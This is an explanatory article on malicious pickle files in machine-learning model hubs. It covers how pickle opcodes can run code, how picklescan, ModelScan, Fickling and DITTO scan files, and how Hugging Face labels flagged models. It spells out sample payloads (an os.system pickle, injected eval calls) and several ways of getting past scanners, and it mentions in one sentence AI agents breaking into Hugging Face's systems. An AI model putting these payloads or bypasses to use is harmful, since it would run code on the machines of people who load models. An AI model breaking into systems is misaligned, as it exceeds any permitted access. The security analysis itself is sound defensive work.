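# Scanning pickle files on model hubs during the move to safetensors

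## Why can loading a model file run code?

A trained machine-learning model is mostly a large collection of numbers, called weights. People share a model by saving its weights to a file and uploading the file to a model hub, a website where others can download it. Many model files still use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the program loading it carries out, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the computer of whoever loads it. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on differences between programs that read pickle. Hugging Face and other hubs scan pickle files for harmful instructions while model authors move to safetensors, a format that holds only data.

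### What a model file holds

PyTorch, the main library for building models, stores a model's weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Its developers advise saving a "state dict", a dictionary that gives each tensor a name. PyTorch's guide to saving and loading, *Serialization semantics*, shows a five-entry state dict for a single small layer. The entries include `weight`, `bias` and a count of the batches the layer has processed. A large language model's state dict has the same form but far more entries.

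Such a dictionary doesn't need to contain any programs, but researchers used pickle because it was convenient. Python's official manual page, *pickle*, compares it with JSON, a common text format for data. By default, JSON can represent only some of Python's built-in types and no programmer-defined classes, while pickle can represent a very large range of objects, many of them with no extra work. A researcher can save a single tensor, a nested list of tensors or a whole model object with `torch.save`, PyTorch's saving function, and load it later with `torch.load`.

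Torch, PyTorch's predecessor for the language Lua, had a file format that its developers wrote from scratch. PyTorch's developers chose pickle instead. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, relying on pickle made saving robust and kept it in line with Python's conventions, but it also meant less control and files that Lua could not read.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based ones, which limit a file to a fixed schema, and code-based ones, which contain instructions for rebuilding objects. Pickle is code-based, and the risk comes from what those instructions can do when the file is loaded.

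### The pickle machine

In the reference kept with Python's source code, its developers define a pickle as a program for a virtual "pickle machine". The machine executes each instruction, or opcode, once and in order until it reaches `STOP`, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Opcodes mainly work on a stack, adding objects to the top and removing them from it. A separate numbered store, the memo, holds objects that later opcodes reuse. When the machine stops, the object on top of the stack is the result of loading.

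Loading a pickle file that holds only simple data is harmless. Hugging Face's explanation of the format, *Pickle Scanning*, gives the example of a file that stores one line of text. The file contains five opcodes, and the main one pushes the text onto the stack.

Objects of other classes are harder, because pickle does not store the code of a class or function. It stores only its name and the name of the module (the Python file or package) that contains it, so the loading program must find the class or function on its own machine. The opcode `GLOBAL` reads the two names from the file, imports the module and pushes the class or function onto the stack. `STACK_GLOBAL` does the same with names already on the stack. Importing a module can itself run code, because Python executes the module's contents the first time it imports it.

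The opcode `REDUCE` then takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result back onto the stack. Its name comes from `__reduce__`, a method that programmers can add to a class to specify how Python should rebuild its objects. When Python saves an object with this method, it calls the method and writes the function and arguments it returns into the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy library whose tensor class returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file to read. On loading, `REDUCE` calls that function with the file name to rebuild the tensor.

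A pickle file can name functions for Python to call when rebuilding an object, but Python never checks whether a function has anything to do with rebuilding one. The file can name any function that Python can import on the victim's computer, including those that delete files or start other programs.

The opcodes `NEWOBJ`, `INST` and `OBJ` create instances of classes, and `BUILD` fills in an object's attributes, sometimes by calling another method of its class. The `EXT` opcodes import objects by number from a registry of known objects. Harmless files also use many of these opcodes, so an import or a call is only weak evidence of bad intent.

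Python's developers knew about this danger long before public model hubs existed. Up to version 2.2, the loader checked that a function was marked safe before calling it. The developers removed those checks in version 2.3 and abandoned "any pretense" that pickles from untrusted parties might be safe to load. They wrote that nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and that no use of pickle justified the expense of one. Python's manual now warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

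### A file that prints a message

The same manual has a complete example of a pickle that runs a command, in 35 bytes (`\n` stands for a line break):

`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

| Bytes | Opcode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system` | `GLOBAL` | Python imports the module `os` and pushes its function `system` |
| `(` | `MARK` | A marker goes onto the stack |
| `S`, then `'echo hello world'` | `STRING` | The text goes onto the stack |
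| `t` | `TUPLE` | Everything above the marker becomes one set of arguments |
| `R` | `REDUCE` | Python calls `os.system` with the text and pushes the return value |
| `.` | `STOP` | The machine ends and returns the top of the stack |

The function `os.system` passes its text to the operating system as a command. Here the command is `echo`, which prints "hello world" on the screen, but any other command could take its place. The program that loaded the file receives 0, which means the command succeeded.

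A victim who expected a model and got a zero would notice. Hugging Face's explanation shows how to hide the call in a file that still works. The example starts with an ordinary pickle containing a sentence and uses Fickling, an open-source tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, to add a few opcodes at the front. These import `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs source code supplied as text, and call it on a line that prints a message. When a program loads the file, the message appears, but the program still gets the sentence, because `STOP` takes only the top value on the stack and the value that `exec` returned lies below it. A pickle cannot contain functions, but this hardly limits an attacker who uses `exec`, because they can write a whole program as a string.

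The trick works just as well on a real model. In *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), Trail of Bits saves the image-recognition model MobileNet with PyTorch and injects a print statement. Loading the model with `torch.load` then prints "Never trust a pickle".

### How PyTorch packs a model

Since PyTorch 1.6, `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive rather than a single bare pickle. One entry, `data.pkl`, holds the pickled object without its tensor values. Those are stored as raw bytes in a folder called `data`, with one file for each block of storage. Two small entries record the format version and the byte order.

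In place of the numbers, `data.pkl` has a reference that gives the storage's type, the name of its file in the folder, the device it came from and its number of elements. The loader supplies the matching block each time the pickle machine reaches such a reference. Nearly all of a large model file is therefore inert, and an attacker needs only the tiny part that contains the instructions.

The older layout has no archive around it. In PyTorch's source code, `torch.save` writes this layout as five separate pickles followed by the raw numbers. The pickles contain, in order, a number that identifies the format, a version number, a description of the system, the model object and a list of storage names. An even older layout used TAR archives. `torch.load` still reads all of these layouts. It checks whether the file is a ZIP archive and, if not, uses the older readers. Model authors can still produce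 the pre-ZIP layout by setting one option when they save.

Trail of Bits lists eight layouts that people call a "PyTorch file", and `torch.load` can parse four of them. Anyone inspecting a model before loading it first has to work out which pickles the loader would find in it, and where.

### Fewer instructions, or none

PyTorch addresses this risk with weights-only loading, which reads pickle files using a restricted set of operations. It builds on the pickle loader's `find_class` method, which handles every import in a file and which a programmer can replace with a version that refuses most names. Python's manual includes a short example loader that accepts only five harmless classes and stops the "hello world" file with an error.

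In weights-only mode, PyTorch calls only the functions and builds only the classes needed for a state dict of plain tensors, plus some primitive types, and a file cannot make it import anything. A file that names any other function or class fails to load. The user can then allow the missing name or turn the mode off, but the error message includes advice to do either only if the file comes from a trusted source. The mode became available as an option in PyTorch 1.13 and became the default in 2.6. Even in this mode, a file can exhaust the machine's resources, and PyTorch's developers think memory corruption "might still be possible".

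The protection also depends on the person who loads the file. Older versions of PyTorch do not turn it on by default, and PyTorch's developers recommend turning it off for old files that contain a whole model object. Some libraries built on PyTorch turn it off for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, does this because its models need functions outside the permitted set.

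Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022 and credits it to Nicolas Patry. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header that follows. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and two offsets, which mark where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file is the tensors' bytes. In the Safetensors specification's example, a tensor of 16-bit numbers has the shape 1 by 16 by 256. It holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so its offsets must be 8,192 bytes apart.

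A short script in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists all the tensors in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, without downloading any weights. It fetches only the first eight bytes of the model's file and then the header.

Pickle and safetensors files both contain names, but only a pickle loader looks them up among Python's functions and classes. A safetensors loader uses a name such as `h.10.ln_1.weight` only as a label. The format has no opcode for an import or a call, so a safetensors file with `os.system` in its header just has a tensor with a strange name. This restriction also means that a safetensors file cannot hold a whole model object, so the program that loads it must already have the model's code.

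A flaw in the loading software could in principle still let an attacker in, so an outside review mattered. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the loader did not check the header strictly enough against the size of the data. An attacker could append bytes to a valid file so that other software would read it as a PDF or a ZIP archive, for example. Trail of Bits later described a finding of this kind as resolved. According to Safetensors' design notes, the format's designers also capped the header at 100 megabytes so that nobody can overload a loader with an enormous one.

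### Who attacks whom

Kellas and colleagues define the threat in a way that fits most research on the subject. The victim downloads a model from an untrusted source, such as a public hub, and loads it with a trustworthy library. The attacker controls the pickle file and wants to run Python code, called the payload, on the victim's machine. The payload can run during loading, before the victim uses the model. The file can also replace one of the model object's methods so that the payload runs when the victim first uses the model.

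Anyone who can upload a file can be an attacker, and one way to attract victims is to give the file a name close to that of a well-known model. Potential victims include researchers at their own workstations, companies that copy models from a hub to internal servers, and services that load models for their customers. The payload usually has the same rights as the program that loaded the file, so on a workstation it may be able to read private documents and the access keys to other systems. Payloads in malicious files on Hugging Face have collected details of the machine, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, which let an attacker type commands on the victim's computer from another machine.

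Kellas and colleagues leave out attacks on the weights, in which someone alters the numbers so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs. Safetensors does not prevent these attacks, because altered weights are still valid data.

### Why hubs could not wait for a new format

Hugging Face wrote its explanation of pickle while safetensors was still an experiment. Its first advice was not to use pickle, but it then acknowledged that the format "isn't going anywhere soon", because agreeing on a replacement and starting the change would take time.

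Old files made the problem worse. Python's developers never change the meaning of an opcode, so a pickle from years ago remains readable, and any payload in it can still run. Authors who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it for older programs. Qin and colleagues still found pickle files in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

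In the meantime, Hugging Face users had two ways to limit the danger. They could load weights saved by TensorFlow or Flax, two other libraries whose files did not have the problem, if the author had supplied them. They could also use only models from authors they trusted and check the cryptographic signature on an upload, though a signature shows only where a file came from. Neither helped much with a stranger's PyTorch model that existed only as a pickle, so the hub began to scan every pickle file on upload and display its imports.

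## How does a scanner judge a pickle file without running it?

A pickle file has no loops or conditions, so a program can read its opcodes once, in order, and list every instruction the loader would carry out, without running any of them itself. This is called static scanning.

A scanner can also load the file and watch what it does. A research tool called ModelTracer works this way. Qin and colleagues left it out of their comparison of scanners because it loads a possibly malicious file before analysing it, which makes it unsafe to run on one's own machine. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickles with machine learning, makes a similar objection to restricted loaders such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, since they also load a file that may be harmful and may get past their restrictions. A static scanner avoids this risk, but it has to judge the file by its instructions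 alone.

Hugging Face uses picklescan, an open-source scanner by Matthieu Maitre that anyone can install to check a model before loading it. Its documentation, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* on PyPI, Python's public package index, gives commands for scanning a local file, a folder, a web address or a model on Hugging Face.

### Finding the pickle

picklescan first has to decide what kind of file it has. A security advisory, Corgea's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch*, quotes the code that did this in an earlier version. The code goes by the file's extension first. It passes files with a PyTorch extension to a reader for PyTorch models. Files with a NumPy extension go to a separate reader, because files from NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, can also contain pickles. For any other extension, it checks whether the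 file is a ZIP archive and opens it if so.

In a PyTorch archive, the scanner must next find the entries that contain pickles. Usually it needs to examine only `data.pkl` and can skip the tensor bytes. With PyTorch's older layout, it must keep reading past the first `STOP`, because more pickles follow and the loader reads them too. Picklescan added support for 7z, another archive format, in version 0.0.20, according to the changelog reproduced on Safety CLI's *Picklescan* page.

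### From opcodes to imports

Picklescan relies on `genops`, a function included with Python that reads opcodes without executing them. According to the comments in Python's source code, `genops` returns each opcode with its argument and its position in the file.

A scanner can easily recover an import from `GLOBAL` because the opcode's argument contains the module and function names. `STACK_GLOBAL` takes the names from the stack, and a scanner that only reads a list of opcodes has no stack. picklescan therefore searches back through the earlier opcodes for the two strings the loader would find there. The names may also come from the memo, so the scanner has to track what the file has stored in it. This step is easy to get wrong, and Corgea's *Picklescan has pickle parsing logic flaw* describes a version whose backward search missed the first opcode in the file.

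The result is a list of pairs, each with a module and a name. picklescan compares every pair with two lists in its source code. According to picklescan's contributor instructions on GitHub, `_safe_globals` is an allowlist and `_unsafe_globals` is a denylist ("global" is Python's term for anything a pickle imports by name). An entry can cover a single function or a whole module. For example, version 0.0.21 added everything in `pip`, Python's package installer, to the denylist.

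Some imports are on neither list. Qin and colleagues describe picklescan as a hybrid of allowlist and denylist, and in one of their tests it flagged an import for being unknown. How strict the tool is therefore depends partly on how its user treats these warnings. Rejecting every file with an unknown import in effect makes it an allowlist, while ignoring the warnings makes it a denylist.

Finally, picklescan prints a summary and returns an exit code, a number that other programs can read. The codes follow the convention used by ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. The code is 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. An automated check that rejects files only when the code is 1 will accept every file that picklescan could not read.

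### Two files, two verdicts

Suppose a user downloads two files, `tensor.bin` and `command.bin`, both ZIP archives in PyTorch's current layout. A researcher made `tensor.bin` by saving a single tensor with `torch.save`, and an attacker made `command.bin` by replacing `data.pkl` with the 35-byte "hello world" pickle from Python's manual.

For `command.bin`, `genops` returns the pickle's six opcodes. Only the first, `GLOBAL` at position 0 with the argument `os system`, is an import, so the list of imports has one entry.

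The pickle in `tensor.bin` is longer and has three imports. One is a function, `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, which PyTorch uses to rebuild a tensor from its stored numbers and shape. The other two are classes, one that identifies the type of the stored numbers and one that is an ordinary kind of Python dictionary.

| File | Imports | Dangerous imports | Exit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tensor.bin` | `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, `torch.FloatStorage`, `collections.OrderedDict` | 0 | 0 |
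| `command.bin` | `os.system` | 1 | 1 |

Both verdicts are right. `genops` had returned the command, but picklescan did not use it. The verdict would be the same if the command deleted every file on the disk, or if the pickle imported `os.system` and never called it.

Scan reports can show a different module name from the one in the source code. The security training company 8kSec built a similar malicious file and ran picklescan on it, and the tool reported a dangerous import called `posix system`. On Linux and macOS, Python's `os` module gets its `system` function from a module called `posix`, and Python writes that name into the pickle. On Windows the module is called `nt`. A denylist therefore needs `os.system`, `posix.system` and `nt.system` to catch this one function.

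The example in picklescan's documentation is `totally-harmless-model`, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face. picklescan reports that `archive/data.pkl` inside the model file imports `__builtin__ eval`. The function `eval` evaluates a Python expression supplied as text. Its module is called `__builtin__` in Python 2 and `builtins` in Python 3, so this function too has more than one name.

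### ModelScan covers more formats

*ModelScan* is a later open-source scanner from Protect AI, a security firm that now belongs to Palo Alto Networks. In its announcement, Protect AI thanked Maitre and called picklescan a heavy inspiration. ModelScan's documentation loosely describes the tool as reading a file one byte at a time, as if it were text, and looking for signatures of unsafe code. For pickles it must also interpret opcodes, because the mistake in handling `STACK_GLOBAL` that Corgea describes affected both tools.

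ModelScan's main addition is support for model formats that do not use pickle. The announcement lists H5, used by the Keras library, and SavedModel, used by TensorFlow. A SavedModel file describes a model as a network of operations, some of which can read or write files on the computer that runs the model. A sample report in the copy of ModelScan's documentation on Socket, a software security site, flags two of them, `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. A list of pickle imports would not include these operations because a SavedModel file contains no pickle.

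This wider coverage helps a company that receives models in many formats, but it has mattered less on public hubs so far. Kellas and colleagues write that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and they knew of no real attacks through SavedModel.

ModelScan gives the user much the same evidence about a pickle file as picklescan does. Qin and colleagues note that both tools print the name of a dangerous import without showing how the file uses it. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, so it is more likely than picklescan to let an unknown import through.

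### Fickling turns a pickle into Python

Fickling, the tool that Hugging Face used to hide a call in a harmless pickle, can also analyze pickles without running them. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), which introduced the tool, describes Fickling's own version of the pickle machine, which executes a file symbolically by recording what each operation would produce instead of performing it. At `REDUCE`, for example, it replaces the function's name and arguments on the stack with a written description of the call. By the end of the file, it has a short Python program that does the same thing as the pickle.

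Trail of Bits demonstrates this with a pickle that contains a small list. After someone injects a print statement into the file, Fickling turns it into these two lines:

```
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
```

The first line is the payload, and the second is the object that the victim expects. A list of the file's imports would contain only `eval`, but these lines also show the call and its argument, and that the program never uses the call's return value.

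Fickling's automatic check uses this last detail. PyPI's *Fickling* page, which documents the version from November 2026, shows a report on a file that calls `eval`. The report gives the file the severity `OVERTLY_MALICIOUS` both because it calls `eval` and because it assigns the result to a variable that it never uses again. A genuine model file calls functions to build parts of the model, so a call whose result is never used is suspicious, whatever the function's name. Checking for unused results could catch a function that no denylist includes, but an attacker can avoid this check by making the result part of the object that the file returns. The "hello world" pickle does this by accident, because the object it returns is the return value of `os.system`.

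In that sample report, `eval` receives the text `[5, 6, 7, 8]`, which only creates a list of four numbers. Fickling includes the argument in its report but bases its verdict on the function's name. That rule is sensible for `eval`, since a model file has little reason to use it, but a person has to read the argument to find out what the payload does.

Fickling also reports a clean result more cautiously. When it finds nothing wrong with a file, it warns that the pickle "may still be unsafe" and tells the user not to load it if it comes from an untrusted source.

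Decompiling also has drawbacks. The Python program for a real model can be long, and Qin and colleagues found that the important lines can be hard to find among the routine steps that rebuild the model. In one malicious model from Hugging Face, they recorded 258 states of the pickle machine, only two of which mattered, the import of `eval` and its use. Fickling also decompiles only the pickle. If the file calls a library function, the decompiled program contains the function's name and arguments but not its code, so a reader who doesn't know the function has to look it up.

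### One function, two purposes

A scanner can easily flag a function that has no place in a model file. But many functions are useful both to attackers and to people who make ordinary models, so their names are weak evidence of whether a file is malicious.

Python's `getattr`, for example, takes an object and a piece of text, and returns the part of the object with that name. Models in the YOLO family, which find objects in images, can use it while loading to rebuild some of their components. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach a function without importing that function by name. Python's `logging` module imports `os`, so a pickle can import `os` from `logging` and then use `getattr` to fetch `system` from it. `system` then appears in the file only as text, so `os.system` is missing from the list of imports.

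A scanner that judges files by function names must either ignore `getattr`, which lets this trick through, or treat it as dangerous, which flags harmless YOLO models. picklescan treats it as dangerous. Qin and colleagues inspected the files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged every one of the inspected files.

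The arguments would usually show whether a call is harmless, since rebuilding a model can involve fetching a neural network layer but not `system`. But picklescan does not report the arguments, so the user has to find them another way. After Hugging Face showed a warning about suspicious imports in a popular language model from the flair library, Kellas and colleagues went through the file's operations by hand, then read flair's source code to check that the library needed them. The model was harmless. Few people who download a model will do this much work, and many would not know how to.

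### A list that is never finished

A denylist catches only functions that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. It would have to cover every dangerous function in every library that a victim might have installed, because an attacker needs only one that is missing. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls such coverage impossible in practice.

Besides obvious dangers such as `os.system` and `eval`, a scanner has to look for the many functions in large libraries that run code for legitimate reasons, such as testing programs or measuring their speed. Picklescan's instructions for contributors give an example from PyTorch, `run_autograd_prof`, which belongs to a tool for finding slow parts of a program. The function runs the code it receives and measures how long each step takes. Anyone who can load a PyTorch model has PyTorch installed, so an attacker could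 count on many victims having this module.

The same instructions describe how to add an entry to the denylist. After a bug report or security advisory, a contributor writes a small pickle that calls the function and a test that checks whether picklescan flags it. The test should fail at first, then pass once the contributor adds the function to the denylist. This procedure keeps the same gap from reopening, but it begins only after someone has found the gap, and users' scanners will miss the function until they install the new version. piwheels' *picklescan* page lists 20 versions released between late February 2025 and early March 2026. Some fixed the way picklescan opens archives, and others extended the denylist.

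A function can be dangerous without running commands. Trail of Bits uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that used an import to fetch a different, attacker-controlled model from the internet, and the site's scanners did not detect it. Such a function may look like an ordinary part of a machine-learning library, and whether it belongs on a denylist depends on where the replacement model comes from.

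Kellas and colleagues tested the approach by building two malicious models. One used functions missing from the scanners' denylists, and the other indirectly called functions that were on them. Both got past two leading scanners. The second is a bigger problem for denylists because a longer list would not necessarily have caught it.

In its explanation of pickle scanning, Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof". The company says it does not actively audit Python packages and maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. An allowlist such as Fickling's avoids the need to foresee every dangerous function, but it flags harmless models that use anything not on the list.

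### Reading the file as the loader does

Even a perfect list would not help if the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. This is called a parser mismatch, and it can happen at any of the steps above.

Some mismatches arise because the scanner and the loader locate the pickle differently. `torch.load` checks a file's contents, while the version of picklescan that Corgea quotes checked the extension first. If a file with a PyTorch extension did not have the expected contents, that version recorded an error and returned an empty list of imports. Python's ordinary pickle loader would still have run the payload in that file. Other versions of picklescan crashed on altered ZIP archives that PyTorch could open, or overlooked pickles with unusual extensions inside an archive.

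Other mismatches concern what the pickle means. Hugging Face argues that an attack using `eval` always leaves a trace of the import, so reading the opcodes should catch it. Qin and colleagues found a way around this. A pickle can import the registry behind the `EXT` opcodes, add an entry that links a number to `os.system`, and then use the number. None of the file's ordinary import opcodes names `os.system`. A scanner has to track the changes the file makes to the registry as it loads to find out what the number refers to.

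Qin and colleagues built two files of this kind and tried all three tools on them. picklescan flagged both files, but only because they imported something unfamiliar from the module that manages the registry. It did not detect that they led to `os.system`. ModelScan scanned both and found nothing wrong. Fickling could not scan either because of a bug in how it reads binary data.

Their own scanner, DITTO, deals with the first kind of mismatch by using the real loader to find the pickle. It calls the normal loading function, such as `torch.load`, and takes over just before Python would run the pickle's instructions, so it gets exactly the pickles that function would have loaded. This works only if DITTO calls the right function. By default it chooses one from the file's extension, which can be misleading, so users can also specify the function they intend to use.

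## What do model hubs scan, and what happens to a flagged file?

Hugging Face scans the imports of every uploaded pickle, runs an antivirus program and uses scanners from outside companies. It shows the results next to the file but in most cases does nothing more, so anyone can still download a flagged file.

### From a commit to a label

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds its files and a record of every saved change, called a commit. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a scan. In an older version of that page, Hugging Face wrote that visiting a repository's page could also trigger one.

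Hugging Face's own system runs two checks. The antivirus program ClamAV looks for all kinds of malware, and a separate import scan covers pickle files. Hugging Face needed the import scan because ClamAV did not cover pickle-based attacks at the time.

Hugging Face has scanned uploaded model files for unsafe code since November 2021, according to the news article *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models*. Hugging Face had an internal tool similar to picklescan before it began contributing to picklescan.

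In Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model*, where the import scan has flagged a file, a notice above the list of files reads, "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe." Next to the file, the page lists one detected import, `__builtin__.exec`. The hub also lists the imports of harmless pickles, but highlights only imports that look suspicious.

A file that passes the malware scan gets an "ok" badge. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan or going through one, or the scan may have hit an error. Scans take a few minutes at most, so a missing badge on an old file probably means an error. File size could be one cause. In the forum thread *ClamAV*, a user reported that the program could not scan files larger than 2 gigabytes, which many models exceed, and asked how the hub scanned them.

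One unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again, but this is not always practical. In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether a flagged 485-megabyte pickle could get their account closed. Someone replied that the flag was only a warning to users and the owner. Harsh12 answered that deleting the file would break the app that used it, which was part of a university project.

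Owners can appeal a label they think is wrong, but the procedure is informal. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owner of a model that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities asked how to report a mistaken warning. Another user, who wasn't sure of the procedure either, pointed to an email address in Hugging Face's explanation of pickle scanning.

### The outside scanners

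Protect AI, which released ModelScan, criticised Hugging Face's checks before contributing to them. For *Taking Security at Face Value*, it ran ModelScan on more than 400,000 models and compared the results with Hugging Face's labels. It found 3,354 models that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

Protect AI blamed most of these omissions on the hub's scanner, which read pickle files but no other popular model format. A few were plain failures, such as a repository that called `exec` but had no unsafe label. In other repositories, the hub had detected a dangerous call but showed no warning banner. Protect AI was selling a product to deal with these problems, and its count included every model that could run code, whether or not the code was malicious. Even so, its findings showed that visitors could not assume a repository without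 a banner had been thoroughly checked.

Guardian became Hugging Face's first outside scanner in October 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, it examines the files in public repositories, as the internal system does. Hugging Face redesigned its pages to show results from several scanners. Guardian mainly added coverage of more formats, such as Keras models, which can contain Lambda layers that run Python code written by the model's author.

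Protect AI also runs huntr, a programme that pays researchers for reporting security flaws. By April 2025 it had received more than 200 reports about model files and used them to improve Guardian, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. Guardian's new checks included one for archives that can write to the user's disk when a program loads them and one for llamafile, a format that combines a model with the program that runs it. Protect AI says Guardian alerted Hugging Face users to models affected by a critical flaw in Keras before the flaw became public.

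JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software, announced its own scanner for the hub in March 2025 (JFrog, 2025). The scanner extracts and decompiles the code in a model to work out what it does, including how it uses functions such as `getattr`. This analysis is meant to reduce false alarms. The scanner also checks configuration files, which can contain harmful code. JFrog publishes explanations of the threats it finds and the warnings it dismisses.

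The partnership also introduced a "JFrog Certified" checkmark, meant to show developers which models are safer to use, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025). A checkmark gives users more reason to trust a file than the absence of a warning does. Hugging Face's own explanation of pickle scanning leaves users responsible for checking files.

Cisco, the company behind ClamAV, announced its partnership with Hugging Face when the hub had nearly 1.9 million models. Cisco had updated ClamAV to detect dangerous code in common model files, including those ending in `.pt` and `.pkl`, so the antivirus program now covered at least some of the attacks that had required a separate import scan. The feature was free to all ClamAV users. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, said the update allowed the hub to offer "comprehensive protection" against both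 ordinary malware and threats specific to AI models, which is a much stronger promise than the hub's documentation makes.

In October 2025 Hugging Face added VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. xcid and bquintero (2025), in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, wrote that VirusTotal would continuously scan all of the hub's more than 2.2 million public repositories, but the process they described is closer to looking up a record. When someone visits a page, the hub takes each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed a file with the same hash. If so, the page shows the result. The hub does not send the file to VirusTotal.

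This lookup can catch known malware that someone uploads again unchanged, but not a newly written malicious pickle or a known one with even a single byte changed, because the change gives the file a different hash. VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan to its analysis, which would help only with files that someone had submitted to it.

Hugging Face has since sent whole files to VirusTotal in at least one case. After AI agents broke into the company's systems in 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer studied a set of repositories connected with the attack. HiddenLayer reports that Hugging Face uploaded all the files in those repositories to VirusTotal, where subscribers can still examine them.

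The two commercial scanners, Protect AI and JFrog, remained part of the hub in 2026, and both appeared in the security menu of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* in late July. Protect AI's new owner, Palo Alto Networks, keeps a public database of scan results with entries as recent as August. The last scan listed there for BERT, a widely used language model from Google, dates from November 2025, so a verdict can be many months old when a user reads it.

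### What counts as an issue

Nobody could inspect these uploads by hand. Cisco put the rate at one new model every seven seconds, or about 12,000 a day. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. In the previous 30 days, it had answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, with a response time of about 8 milliseconds. Most of these requests must have been for stored results, because a new scan of a large model would take far longer.

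Protect AI reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, an average of about seven per model. An issue is anything in a model that Guardian's rules flag, whether or not it is an attack. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The total therefore includes issues in harmless models that run code for ordinary reasons. Protect AI did not say how many issues were malicious, so the total measures how common risky features were on the hub, not how many people were attacking its users.

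Hub scanners label a file "unsafe" if they consider it dangerous and "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker. In March 2025 JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with the "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog argued that people learn to ignore a label they see so often.

In one of JFrog's examples, a Keras model called `vgg16_light` had a Lambda layer that opened the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for a real payload. The existing scanners detected the layer but didn't examine its code, so they gave the model the same "suspicious" label as thousands of harmless ones.

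### When scanners disagree

Hugging Face shows results from different scanners side by side, so a visitor can find a warning from one and a pass from another on the same file. Its demonstration repository has a file called `danger.dat` with a report from Protect AI, and Hugging Face's page about the JFrog scanner shows a separate JFrog report on that file.

JFrog described disagreeing with other scan results in both directions. It cleared a test file named `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl`, which other scanners had flagged for a harmless use of `getattr`. It also found that loading a model called `transfo-xl`, which the hub had marked as safe, would download and load a second, malicious model.

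JFrog's product manual, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, still warns that some models Hugging Face marks as dangerous are harmless, and that some malicious models have no such mark. The results differ partly because the scanners are designed to detect different things. Guardian flags the ability to run code, JFrog looks for harmful use of that ability, and VirusTotal recognises files it has seen before. A majority vote among them would make little sense, because only one scanner may have examined the relevant code. The published explanations are more useful than the number of warnings, but users need some knowledge of Python to follow them.

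### Warning, blocking and removal

When Hugging Face flags a problem in a model, it usually adds a warning label but doesn't remove the model, and users download it at their own risk, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

Many people never see the warning because they download models with a line of Python code and don't open the website. Protect AI reported, before it became a partner, that a flagged model downloaded and loaded this way produced no warning. The same was true of datasets in which ClamAV had found a virus.

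Programs can get scan results by requesting them. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, someone who downloaded models from the command line asked how to check them first. A reply pointed to the `expand` option in Hugging Face's Python library, which adds security results to a list of a repository's files. The option is off by default because it makes more work for the server. A user has to know that it exists, turn it on and write code that refuses flagged files.

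Companies can have this done for them by routing downloads through a proxy, a server that fetches files for their employees. Cloudsmith, which sells such a service, gives a sample rule in *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. The rule rejects every model that Hugging Face's internal scan has not marked as safe. This includes models with no verdict, which is the cautious way to treat a failed scan. But a model that only JFrog or Protect AI has flagged would pass, because the rule checks only the internal scan.

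JFrog, Cisco and Protect AI, which supply the hub's free warnings, also sell products that do some kind of blocking. A student or independent researcher sees the warning if they visit the page, but has to block the file themselves.

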